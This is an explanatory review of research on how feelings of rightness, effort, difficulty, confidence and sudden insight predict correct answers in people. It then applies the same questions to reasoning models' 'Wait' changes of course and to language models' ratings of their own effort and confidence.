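A tempting wrong answer can come to mind as quickly as a right one. In Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing, for example, A, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The correct choices are A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 3, the two cards named in the rule.

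In one experiment, 104 people did a version of this task with the two-response method, deciding about one card at a time. They chose the cards named in the rule faster than they made other choices, felt surer of those choices and reconsidered them less. The feeling of rightness went with whether a card matched the rule, which is different from whether it tested the rule.

People do have some sense of when an intuitive answer is misleading. In another experiment, 103 people solved four kinds of reasoning problem. Each kind had one version where the intuitive answer agreed with the logical one and another where the two conflicted. People's first answers felt less right to them when there was a conflict. This difference was larger for people with higher cognitive capacity, so the people most likely to give a wrong intuitive answer may also have the weakest sense that it is wrong.

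A low rating also doesn't reliably lead to a better answer. With the normal mouse, the students tested by Stewart and colleagues changed about 15 percent of their answers after reconsidering, but their accuracy only rose from 62.7 to 63.1 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent. These accuracy figures may be unreliable, because the paper mislabels two of its sample arguments. It lists as valid an argument that goes from "no butterflies are insects" and "some rabbits are insects" to "some butterflies are not rabbits". That doesn't follow, since every butterfly could be a rabbit. Its matching "invalid" example is valid. If the scoring contained the same mistake, the accuracy figures would be wrong, but the results for rightness, rethinking time and answer changes would not be affected.

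### Hard-to-read type

If people accept an answer because it came to mind easily, making a problem harder to read might lead them to think more carefully. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre tested this idea in 2007 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems that each bring a wrong answer quickly to mind. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

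Forty Princeton students took the test, half of them in ordinary type and half in small, faint type. Ninety percent of the students who read ordinary type made at least one mistake, compared with 35 percent of those who read the faint type. The result became well known because it suggested a very easy way to improve reasoning.

In 2015, Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no overall benefit. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of three.

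| | Easy-to-read type | Hard-to-read type |
|---|---|---|
| Alter and colleagues (40 people) | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| All 17 experiments (about 7,400 people) | 1.43 | 1.42 |

Hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but did not help them solve the problems. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit for people of higher cognitive ability or in any of the settings or formats they checked.

*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) helps explain why making problems harder to read did not improve reasoning. It distinguishes answer fluency, how quickly a first answer comes to mind, from perceptual fluency, how easily someone can read the problem. Answer fluency predicted the feeling of rightness. In five experiments, hard-to-read type made people spend longer on the problems but affected neither their feeling of rightness nor their accuracy. In two further experiments, it improved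 Cognitive Reflection Test scores among people of high cognitive ability, but the much larger pooled data did not show this effect.

The look of the type did affect judgments in the font-size illusion, so a cue that affects one kind of judgment may not affect another. When people judge whether an answer is right, they seem to rely more on how it came to mind than on how the question looked.

### Effort, difficulty and confidence compared

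Education researchers often ask students how much effort a task took or how difficult it was, and use the ratings to measure cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. Confidence ratings come from a separate line of research. In *Comparing Mental Effort, Difficulty, and Confidence Appraisals in Problem-Solving*, Hoch, Sidi and colleagues (2023) tested all three kinds of rating on the same problems.

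They ran three online experiments with 284, 224 and 238 people, using a different multiple-choice task in each:

- **Word problems** with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if 25 soldiers stand in a row 3 metres apart, the row is 72 metres long, but many people think of 75.
- **Missing-piece puzzles**, in which people saw a silhouette and seven geometric pieces and had to work out in their heads which piece it did not need.
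- **Mental rotation**, in which people had to find the one figure out of five that was a turned copy of another, while the rest were mirror images.

After each problem, people used a sliding scale to rate how much effort they had invested, how much effort the problem had required, how difficult it had been, or how confident they were in their answer. Each group gave only one of these ratings. The groups took about the same time and did about equally well, so differences in performance can't easily explain differences between the ratings.

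Hoch and colleagues calculated each person's correlations separately and averaged them. The table gives gamma correlations for correctness and ordinary (Pearson) correlations for time. In the correctness columns, a negative figure for effort or difficulty means that people gave higher ratings to problems they got wrong.

| Rating | Correctness: word problems | Correctness: missing piece | Correctness: rotation | Correctness: average | Time: average |
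|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort invested | −.06 | −.16 | −.34 | −.18 | .49 |
| Effort required | −.16 | −.24 | −.38 | −.25 | .46 |
| Difficulty | −.17 | −.38 | −.44 | −.32 | .41 |
| Confidence | .34 | .34 | .55 | .41 | −.21 |

Confidence predicted correctness best overall. It was reliably better than either effort rating, but its lead over difficulty could be due to chance. Confidence had a gamma of .41, which means that, leaving ties aside, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 70 percent of the time. The equivalent figures are 66 percent for difficulty and 59 percent for effort invested. On the word problems, effort invested had no reliable relation to correctness.

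The order reverses for time, as people's effort ratings rose markedly the longer they spent on a problem, while their confidence fell only slightly. Hoch and colleagues conclude that effort ratings largely reflect fluency and are therefore a poorer guide to success. But it would be unfair to call the link with time a bias, because someone who says that a slow problem took more effort may be answering accurately. The mistake would be to read that answer as an estimate of success.

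Confidence discriminated best, but it was badly calibrated. On the word problems, people averaged 81 percent confidence but got 56 percent right. The gap was about as wide on the missing-piece puzzles, at 68 percent confidence and 42 percent correct, and narrower on mental rotation, at 81 percent confidence and 73 percent correct.

Each participant gave only one kind of rating, so the experiments can't show whether effort ratings help predict which answers are right when confidence ratings are already known. A person might be 70 percent confident in each of two answers but have worked much harder on one, and that difference in effort could still help predict which answer is wrong. Hoch and colleagues also chose tasks that people could solve given enough time, so the results may not apply to problems people can't solve.

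### Two reasons for working hard

Effort is a less direct sign of success than confidence because people work hard for different reasons. Effort is data-driven when the material requires it, and goal-driven when someone chooses to make it because the result matters to them. Students tested by Koriat and colleagues showed goal-driven effort when they studied some word pairs longer for a larger reward.

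People can report the same effort on two problems but have very different chances of being right. Suppose a student rates her effort at 80 out of 100 on two exam questions. One was hard, and she has a 40 percent chance of being right. The other was easy but worth double marks, so she checked it three times and has a 95 percent chance. Low effort is also ambiguous, since the problem may have been easy or the person may have given up. Hoch and colleagues note that people may not be motivated to put in the effort that very complex problems need.

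Hoch and colleagues asked one question about the effort a problem required and another about the effort the person invested. They expected required effort to predict correctness better, since invested effort depends partly on the person's choices. It did so in all three experiments, but the difference was not reliable even when they combined the data. Their participants received a fixed payment and had no particular reason to try harder on one problem than another, so the two kinds of effort may rarely have differed. A stronger test would vary the reward from problem to problem. Researchers who ask language models to rate their effort have to choose between the same two wordings.

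In a 2024 meta-analysis, David and colleagues examined how perceived effort relates to people's judgments of their own learning and to their actual learning. More perceived effort went with lower judgments (a standardised coefficient of −.19), and higher judgments went with better learning (.29). Multiplying the two gives an indirect relation between effort and learning of about −.05. Learners do treat effort as a sign of poor learning, but across this literature it is a very weak one.

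Effort ratings also depend on feedback and on when people give them. Hoch and colleagues describe an experiment by Raaijmakers and co-workers, who told half of their participants that they had done well on a complex problem and the other half that they had done badly, regardless of their actual performance. Those told they had done well reported investing less effort, so a rating made after someone learns the result may partly reflect the result. In a study by van Gog and co-workers, people who gave a single rating at the end of a series of tasks reported more load than the average of ratings made after each task.

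### What makes something feel difficult

Difficulty predicted correctness better than effort did, but how difficult a problem feels depends on more than how hard it is. In *Subjective experience of difficulty depends on multiple cues*, Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche (2017) studied this feeling in a task simple enough to separate the cues that contribute to it.

In an experiment by Desender and colleagues, 31 people saw an arrow and pressed a key to show whether it pointed left or right. Just before it, a smaller arrow flashed for 34 milliseconds, too briefly for them to see. This hidden arrow pointed the same way as the visible one on half of the trials and the opposite way on the rest, prompting the wrong response. After each trial, people said whether responding had felt more or less difficult. The researchers analysed these judgments only for trials with correct responses.

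Three things affected the judgments:

- **Conflict.** People called 85.3 percent of trials easy when the two arrows agreed and 56.6 percent when they conflicted.
- **Speed.** The faster people responded, the more often they called a trial easy.
- **Repetition.** People called 77.0 percent of trials easy when the correct key was the same as on the previous trial, and 70.1 percent when it was different.

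Each cue had an effect even after the analysis controlled for the others. Conflict therefore added to the feeling of difficulty beyond what slower responses could explain. People seem to have sensed the conflict itself without seeing the arrow that caused it.

The cues differed in how well they predicted errors. People made four times as many errors when the arrows conflicted (3.2 percent against 0.8 percent), so conflict was a useful warning. Repeating a key made responses about 11 milliseconds faster and trials feel easier, but made no detectable difference to errors. Because people responded correctly on almost 97 percent of trials, most responses that felt difficult were correct, even though a feeling of difficulty can indicate a higher risk of error.

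Desender and colleagues then tried to change how much weight people gave to each cue. Over three days, they trained 21 people to judge difficulty by conflict and 25 others to judge it by speed, giving them feedback on whether each judgment matched the cue. In the first group, the gap in "easy" judgments between agreeing and conflicting trials grew from 21.7 to 34.4 percentage points. In the second group, speed came to influence judgments much more, while the gap due to conflict shrank from 3.1 points to 0.4.

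Some of this change came from the instructions alone. Before anyone had received feedback, the gap due to conflict was already 19 points in the group told to attend to conflict and 6 points in the group told to attend to speed. Desender and colleagues acknowledge that people may have followed the instructions without feeling anything different. The hidden arrows were also slightly visible to the group that trained on conflict. Even so, the results show that people's difficulty ratings depend partly on what they think they are being asked to rate.

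### Difficulty ratings in linear algebra

A university mathematics test is closer to the situations in which people use these feelings. In *Feeling the Difficulty of Mathematics*, Fazlija (2024) had 90 engineering students in Switzerland rate the difficulty of 20 multiple-choice linear algebra problems, which ranged from adding two vectors to problems that needed a good grasp of the theory. The students first saw each problem for 15 seconds and rated it from 0 to 100. After a short break, they took the test and rated each problem again as they finished it. Their lecturers also rated the problems. The students answered 52 percent correctly.

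Fazlija used the ratings to predict which answers were right, and tested the predictions on students whose data had not been used to make them. The table gives the AUROC for two prediction methods.

| Ratings used | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Students, before solving | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Lecturers | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Students, after solving | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Students could judge their chances of solving a problem to some extent after looking at it for 15 seconds, and better after trying it. When Fazlija used the ratings students gave after trying the problem, adding their earlier ratings did not improve the predictions.

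The average ratings suggest that the improvement came mostly from problems the students got wrong. Students who passed fewer than half of the problems rated the ones they got wrong at an average difficulty of 45 before the test and 60 after it. Their average for problems they got right barely changed, from 30 to 31. Stronger students showed the same pattern, going from 37 to 51 on the problems they failed and from 27 to 30 on those they solved. Something about the failed attempts felt difficult, even though no one had told the students their results. Seeing the answer options during the test may have helped them notice when none matched their working.

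The evidence is thin for Fazlija's conclusion that lecturers predicted success better than students did before the test. The lecturers did no better than the students under logistic regression, which keeps the problems in the order of their ratings when it uses a single rating. The decision tree can treat each range of ratings separately. Since every student took the same 20 problems, it could have learned that certain lecturer ratings belonged to problems that other students had found easy, whether or not the lecturers had judged them well. Only five lecturers gave ratings, and one skipped five problems.

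Still, lecturers came close to the students' first ratings, even though they could see only the problems and knew nothing about how a particular student would handle them. Much of the information in a student's first impression of difficulty must therefore be about the problem, and anyone with the right training could supply it.

### When these feelings are accurate

Whether confidence predicts correctness depends heavily on which questions people answer. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, reports 16 experiments in which people chose between two answers to questions from several domains. People were more confident when they chose the answer that most others chose, even on questions where that answer was wrong. Koriat argues that people usually seem good at judging their own answers because they are adapted to the world, so the majority answer is usually right in a representative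 set of questions.

How well confidence predicts correctness depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose that 75 percent of people pick the popular answer to every question, and that they always feel surer than those who pick the other one. If the popular answer is wrong for one question in ten, confidence has an AUROC of 0.86. If it is wrong for three in ten, the AUROC falls to 0.66, and if it is wrong for half of them, confidence is no better than guessing, even though people form their confidence in the same way each time. A test can therefore make people's feelings seem less reliable than they are in daily life if it is made up of trick questions, or more reliable if it has none.

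Confidence predicted correctness very well on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. Zhou and Jia (2023), in *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence*, gave 36 of these puzzles to 37 students, with a minute for each, and found an average gamma of .73 between confidence and correctness. Students took longer over harder puzzles and felt less sure of their answers. In a statistical model, solving time accounted for 44 percent of the relation between a puzzle's difficulty and students' confidence. But the puzzles varied widely in difficulty and became harder within each set, so students could also have lowered their confidence because they were further along. That would raise gamma even if students had no insight into how a particular solution had gone.

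People tend to keep using a cue even when it is no longer valid. In a 2012 study described by Hoch and colleagues, Ackerman and Zalmanov compared conditions where solving time predicted correctness with conditions where it did not, and people felt surer of their quick solutions in both. Quick solutions are therefore worth trusting only when speed reflects skill at that kind of problem.

*Bird's-Eye View of Cue Integration* (Ackerman, 2023) examines several cues at once, comparing how each relates to success with how people use it to judge their success. Any reliable difference counts as a bias. People may use a cue that has no relation to success or overlook one that does. They may also give a valid cue too much or too little weight, or use it in the wrong direction. Ackerman's example of the last error comes from her earlier work with co-workers. When explanations of a solution came with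 uninformative illustrations, people thought they understood the solution better but did worse.

In one of Ackerman's tasks, people judge which of two shapes has the longer perimeter. Area is a tempting cue because larger shapes often have longer perimeters. But cutting a small square out of the corner of a rectangle reduces its area and leaves its perimeter the same. Someone who judges by area will find some of these comparisons easy and get them wrong. Better instructions can improve both people's answers and their confidence judgments, but Ackerman found that the two don't always improve together, so people can learn to solve more problems and still misjudge which ones they have solved.

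## Sudden insight in people and changes of course in reasoning models

Sometimes a solution comes to mind all at once, with a rush of pleasure and a sense that it must be right. Psychologists call this the Aha! experience and have often taken it as a marker of insight, a sudden change in how someone sees a problem. The feeling is a useful but fallible sign that the person is right. Language models that write out their working before they answer sometimes produce similar-looking text, such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate", but in the models tested so far, a change of course has more often gone with a wrong answer.

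### How often sudden solutions are right

Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, asked people whether each solution had come suddenly or through step-by-step analysis. They used four kinds of puzzle. In one, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and looked for a fourth that forms a compound with each of them ("apple"). The others were anagrams, fragmented drawings and rebus puzzles, in which the layout of words or symbols stands for a phrase. People had about 15 seconds per puzzle. In all four experiments, solutions that came suddenly were right more often on average than those reached by analysis.

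Otto gives figures for the word and visual puzzles in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports the same pattern in more than 400 people, who did similar word puzzles and two other tasks in which several clues point to one answer.

| Task | Insight solutions right | Analytic solutions right |
|---|---|---|
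| Word puzzles (2016) | 94% | 78% |
| Visual puzzles (2016) | 78% | 42% |
| Word puzzles (later sample) | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond (later sample) | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond (later sample) | 63% | 34% |

If people had labelled half of their answers as insights, the 2016 figures would give an AUROC of about 0.67 for the word puzzles and 0.69 for the visual ones, which makes insight a moderately good cue. But 94 percent of the answers labelled as insights were correct on one task and only 38 percent on another, so the label is more useful for ranking answers than for judging how far to trust a single one.

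Salvi and colleagues think that insight solutions become conscious only once the unconscious work is complete, so a person has either a whole answer or none. Someone working step by step can always guess when time runs short. The timing of the mistakes fits this explanation. On the word puzzles, 34 percent of the answers people gave in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10 percent of earlier answers, and most of the late mistakes came from analysis. Some of the advantage of insight may therefore depend on the time limit. People may also have had more insights on the easier puzzles.

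Magic tricks are harder to work out. In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 students videos of tricks and asked them how the magician had done each one. The students rated how much each solution felt like an Aha! moment, from 0 to 100. Only 37 percent of their 1,778 solutions were right. The average Aha! rating was 66.5 for right solutions and 52.3 for wrong ones, but 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions were rated above 66.5. Even if 60 percent of the 654 right solutions, or about 392, were also rated above 66.5, most of the solutions rated that highly would be wrong.

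The Aha! rating also overlaps with confidence. Danek and Wiley told students that in an Aha! moment they would be fairly confident of the solution without checking it. Their Aha! ratings correlated .66 with ratings of pleasure and .58 with separate ratings of certainty, so Aha! ratings may predict correct solutions partly because they measure ordinary confidence.

The link with accuracy also varies between kinds of problem. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, used riddles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, so they cover half of it on day 59, not day 30. Students who reported stronger Aha! experiences on these riddles tended to solve more of them (a correlation of .50). The correlation was .41 for word puzzles and .02 for problems that need systematic working, such as finding the two heavy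 coins among four in two weighings. These figures compare students with one another, so they don't show how well any one student's feelings separated right answers from wrong ones. Other researchers have found sizeable effects on logic problems and Raven's matrices. *How Difficult Was It?* mentions a study of Dutch word puzzles whose results did not fit the usual pattern.

Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, tested whether the Aha! feeling depends on seeing a problem in a new way. They gave 377 students four puzzles that involve moving matchsticks or coins, and asked for the first move each student considered. Most people start these puzzles with a wrong idea and have to abandon it. The feeling was strongest in students whose first move was already correct. If it came from seeing the problem in a new way, it should have been strongest in students who started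 badly and then recovered. Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an Aha! from cues, as they do when judging how well they have learned something, and that the cues may include how quickly they found the solution and how pleasant it was to find.

### Unexpected ease

Topolinski and Reber proposed that the Aha! experience comes from a sudden increase in fluency. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work. A person first sees the problem in a way that doesn't make sense, judges it difficult and expects to need a long time. Once they see it differently, the answer comes from memory faster than they expected. The unexpected ease feels good and makes the answer seem right, and the problem no longer seems so hard.

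Moroshkina and colleagues tested this with 160 people and a new set of Russian rebus puzzles. People rated each puzzle's difficulty within five seconds of seeing it, and again once they had solved it or seen the answer. The stronger their Aha! experience, the more their difficulty rating had fallen. Early difficulty ratings also predicted solving time less well when the Aha! was strong, as one would expect if those solutions came sooner than people had predicted. But people gave the second rating after they knew the solution, so a strong Aha! could have made the puzzle seem easier in hindsight.

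*Surprise!* (Becker, Wang and Cabeza, 2024) describes a more direct test by Dubey and colleagues. People saw an anagram for one second, estimated how long it would take them to solve, and then solved it. The more they beat their own estimate, the stronger the Aha!, although differences in difficulty between the anagrams may have contributed. In Becker and colleagues' own experiment, people first estimated their chance of solving each word puzzle. Contrary to what the researchers expected, solutions felt less sudden when people had thought they were unlikely to find them. Unexpected ease may therefore explain suddenness less well than other parts of the Aha! experience.

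### Inducing the feeling artificially

If people treat the feeling as a sign of truth, an Aha! about one thing might make something else seem true. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The dark side of Eureka*. They gave 300 people factual claims with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" (Indiana Public Media, 2023). People solved the anagram and then rated how true the claim was. They gave higher ratings to claims with solved anagrams, even when the claims were false, and the effect was larger when they reported an Aha! experience (0.63 standard deviations).

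The feeling was related to the claim because the anagram was part of it, but unscrambling "lithium" is no evidence about how light lithium is. One weakness of the study is that people may have solved more anagrams in claims they were already inclined to believe, because a plausible sentence makes its scrambled word easier to guess.

A much larger follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, used claims that are hard to prove either way, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". In its first experiment, with 3,000 people, claims seemed truer after people had tried to solve an anagram, truer still if they had solved it, and truest if the solution came with an Aha!. A second experiment, with 1,564 people, varied when the Aha! came. The Aha! raised truth ratings only when it coincided with the claim, but the difference between the two timings was not statistically significant,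 so it is uncertain how much timing matters.

These results are compatible with those of Salvi and colleagues. The feeling carries some information about an answer when it comes from finding that answer, but not when an experimenter produces it by other means, just as ease of reading stops being informative when it comes from the colour of the print.

### Detecting a change of course in a model

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek highlighted passages in which a model broke off with "Wait" and then took another approach, sometimes reaching the right answer. They called this an "aha moment".

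d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, checked how often such changes occur and whether the answers that follow are right. They trained three fairly small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They saved copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, and had each checkpoint attempt every test problem eight times at each of four settings of randomness. This produced just over a million traces.

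The smallest model attempted cryptic crossword clues, the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. The two larger models attempted only the mathematics problems.

A trace counted as changing course only if it passed two checks. A program first searched it for phrases such as "wait", "hold on" or "I was wrong". OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the text after the phrase revised the plan, for example by rejecting an earlier idea or switching methods. Doubtful cases counted as no change. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of six volunteers on 18 of 20 traces, though pairs of volunteers agreed with each other only 70 percent of the time. The method misses any change that the model doesn't put into words.

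d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set a stricter definition of an "Aha!" moment, which applies to one problem at one checkpoint and has three conditions:

- All earlier checkpoints almost always got the problem wrong.
- Earlier checkpoints rarely changed course on it.
- At this checkpoint, attempts that change course are right more often than attempts in general.

Such moments were very rare, and the detector flagged only 1.8 percent of the smallest model's traces. Some of these may be coincidences. In all five mathematics examples in the paper, only one of the eight attempts changed course, and it was also the only right one. Even if changing course were unrelated to being right, both would fall on the same attempt one time in eight.

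### Changes of course and accuracy

Overall, 6.3 percent of the traces contained a change of course. About 70 percent of those came from Rush Hour, which the smallest model almost never solved. Without Rush Hour, the rate was 2.8 percent. The table also includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two larger models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested without training them.

| Model and task | Traces that changed course | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
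|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

In mathematics, every model was much less accurate when it changed course. Further training did not make the changes more helpful.

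The instructions for the crossword task may explain why crosswords look like an exception. They required the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, and they included a worked example that tries a wrong approach to the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish" before reaching INSOLE. The same clue was in the test, and one of the crossword "Aha!" moments printed in the paper copies the example almost word for word. The model attempted each clue 640 times, and only about 200 crossword traces changed course and were right, so a single clue could account for many of them.

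Much of the gap in mathematics arises because models change course more often on problems they tend to get wrong. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 to 8 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model, from 38 to 8 for the larger one, and from 18 to 5 for Llama. A change of course is therefore mostly a sign of a hard problem and only partly a sign that the particular attempt has gone wrong.

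Even the smaller gap doesn't prove that changing course does harm, because a model may change course when its attempt is already failing. Researchers could measure the effect by cutting a trace just before the "Wait", having the model continue it many times with and without a change, and comparing the results. The instructions also limited mathematics answers to 750 tokens, so a model that started again had less room to finish. That limit probably hampered DeepSeek-R1 most, since it normally writes much longer working.

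### Entropy and a prompted second look

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro next asked whether changes of course help when a model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum covers every possible next token, and p is the probability of each. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one token has a probability of 97 percent and three others have 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17. Averaging the entropy over all the tokens in a response gives one figure for the response. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong token.

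Changes of course became more common as entropy rose in crosswords and Rush Hour but less common in mathematics, so they were not simply a sign of high entropy. Among the fifth of the smallest model's mathematics traces with the highest entropy, those that changed course were 7 points less accurate than those that did not, though this difference was not reliable once the analysis controlled for which problem was being solved.

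Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. The researchers ran the smallest model on each problem again, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. On the second attempt, the model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and replaced 23,500 right answers with wrong ones. Accuracy hardly changed in the other two tasks.

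The gain of 8.4 points covers all the mathematics answers, both certain and uncertain. In a larger set of traces (464,000 rather than 320,000), the gain was 15.4 points for the fifth of answers with the highest entropy and 5.8 points for the rest. High-entropy answers were wrong more often to begin with, which left more to correct, but the net gain was also larger as a share of the wrong answers (19 percent against 9 percent).

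It is less clear that entropy can identify which attempt at a given problem needs a second look. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, they found no reliable relation between entropy and success on the second attempt, but a smaller follow-up with three other wordings found a strong one. Entropy may mainly indicate the kinds of problem on which reconsidering helps.

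The benefit also depended on the model. Prompting for a second look raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy by 6.0 points on a small subset of traces, but lowered Llama's by 4.2 points. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did not compare their prompt with a neutral one, so some of the gain could have come from having more room to reason.

### Why "Wait" is not an Aha! rating

In the human studies, people reported how a solution felt once they had it, while in the model studies, researchers inferred a change of course from the text without asking the models for a rating. A person who reports an Aha! is usually confident in a new answer, but "Wait" in a model's text usually introduces doubt about an earlier one. Writing "Wait" is closer to giving up a first answer in the two-response method, and people in those experiments gained little from doing so.

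Wiley and Miller's results weaken the comparison further. The students' Aha! ratings were highest when they had no wrong start to abandon, so even in people the feeling can occur without a change of approach. The low accuracy of traces that change course is therefore weak evidence of whether a model's rating of suddenness or rightness would predict correct answers.

The age of the models limits the findings too. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, and the models the researchers trained were much smaller than either. Newer models have had far more training in long reasoning, and they may be better at recognising when an approach has failed.

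## Model ratings of effort, ability and pleasantness

Researchers can also ask a model to rate how a task went. In May 2026, Bhattacharyya and colleagues published the most direct test of such ratings so far. They gave 12 language models questions from 38 tasks, had the models rate each attempt in seven ways, and checked which ratings predicted whether the answer was right. Effort ratings often predicted correctness better than confidence ratings, the reverse of the result in people. But most of what the effort ratings predicted could also be predicted from another model's estimate of each question's difficulty.

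### The seven ratings

Six of the ratings come from cognitive appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they evaluate a situation, including how pleasant it is, how much effort it demands and whether they can cope with it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues added confidence as a seventh rating because most earlier work on models had relied on it.

| Rating | What the model rated from 1 to 10 | Group |
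|---|---|---|
| Effort | How much effort it expended | Competence |
| Understanding | How well it understood the problem | Competence |
| Ability | Its ability to solve the task | Competence |
| Confidence | How confident it was that its answer was correct | Competence |
| Pleasantness | How pleasant the task was | Affective |
| Goals | Whether solving the task hindered or helped its goals | Affective |
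| Self-esteem | How solving the task affected its self-esteem | Affective |

One prompt contained both the question and the requests for ratings. The model wrote its answer first, then a short description of what it had felt, then the ratings. Confidence always came last, after six other ratings in random order, so that it could not influence them. Those six could still influence confidence, because a model's later text depends on what it has already written.

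Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked how much effort a model expended rather than how much the task required. They reasoned that required effort describes only the task, while expended effort should also depend on the model's capability. They call expended effort "goal-driven", but effort demanded by the problem itself would also produce a high rating.

It is also unclear what a model's effort rating measures. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so the length of its response is an obvious measure of its effort. Yet on the standard tasks, effort ratings correlated at only 0.14 with response length, compared with 0.29 with prompt length. Some models do part of their work in a separate reasoning trace, which may weaken the correlation with response length, but the ratings still don't seem to simply measure how much work the model did.

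The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of tests for language models. They included anagrams, chess positions with a checkmate in one move, and matching Swedish proverbs to German ones. The hard tasks came from newer tests, such as the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 mini. All are well behind the best models of late 2026.

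### Effort against confidence

For each model, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared confidence with whichever rating discriminated best. The table shows the average gain in AUROC, in percentage points.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open-source models | 8.4 | 8.9 |

The best rating was usually effort or ability. Luck explains little of these gains, since each figure is based on about 3,200 questions per model. But someone using a new model would not know in advance which rating to choose, so the smaller gain from always using effort is more relevant in practice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted the tasks into types in five different ways, and their figures imply that effort beat confidence by an average of 2.5 to 5.2 points, depending on the sorting. For GPT, however, effort did worse than confidence in all five, by about 2 to 5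 points.

Stated confidence may also be a weak baseline. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is more closely tied to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

Even a rating that discriminates no better than confidence could be useful if it adds different information, which the experiments on people couldn't test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested it with McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how much a set of predictors improves on a constant guess:

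pseudo-R² = 1 − L(predictors) / L(constant)

L is the log-likelihood, the sum over all answers of the logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual outcome. The constant guess gives every answer the same chance of being right, equal to the overall success rate. Pseudo-R² is 0 if the predictors add nothing and 1 if they predict every outcome with certainty. Even a moderately predictive rating has a low pseudo-R². For example, if half of all answers are right and a rating splits the questions into two equal groups with success rates of 68 and 32 percent, its pseudo-R² is only about 0.10.

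Adding effort to confidence raised pseudo-R² for some open-source models by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. The proprietary models gained less than 0.05 on standard tasks, but on hard tasks adding the ability rating raised Claude's pseudo-R² by 0.115. The ratings therefore contain information beyond confidence. A simple average of all seven predicted failure worse than confidence alone, while statistical methods that learned a weight for each rating did better.

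### What pooling the tasks does to the AUROC

These figures combine questions from very different tasks, which makes discrimination look better than it would within any one task. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly on an easy task and 10 of 100 on a hard one, and rate its effort at 2 on every easy question and 8 on every hard question. Within each task, the ratings don't help identify wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the two tasks raises it to 0.90.

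Bhattacharyya and colleagues found something similar when they compared their ratings with more elaborate ways of asking for confidence. GPT's ability ratings had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as when it listed four possible answers with a confidence for each. For the Qwen model they tested, effort ratings also had an AUROC of 0.89, higher than every method based on confidence. But this comparison used only five tasks, which the researchers had picked to differ from one another. The models' average accuracy ranged from 4 percent, on the pronunciation of Japanese characters, to 89 percent, on questions about cause and effect. Given those accuracies and the number of questions in each task, a rating that reflected only which task a question came from could reach an AUROC of about 0.80.

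Pooling can raise the AUROC of every rating, not just effort. It helps a rating more if the rating varies a lot from task to task, and effort varied the most.

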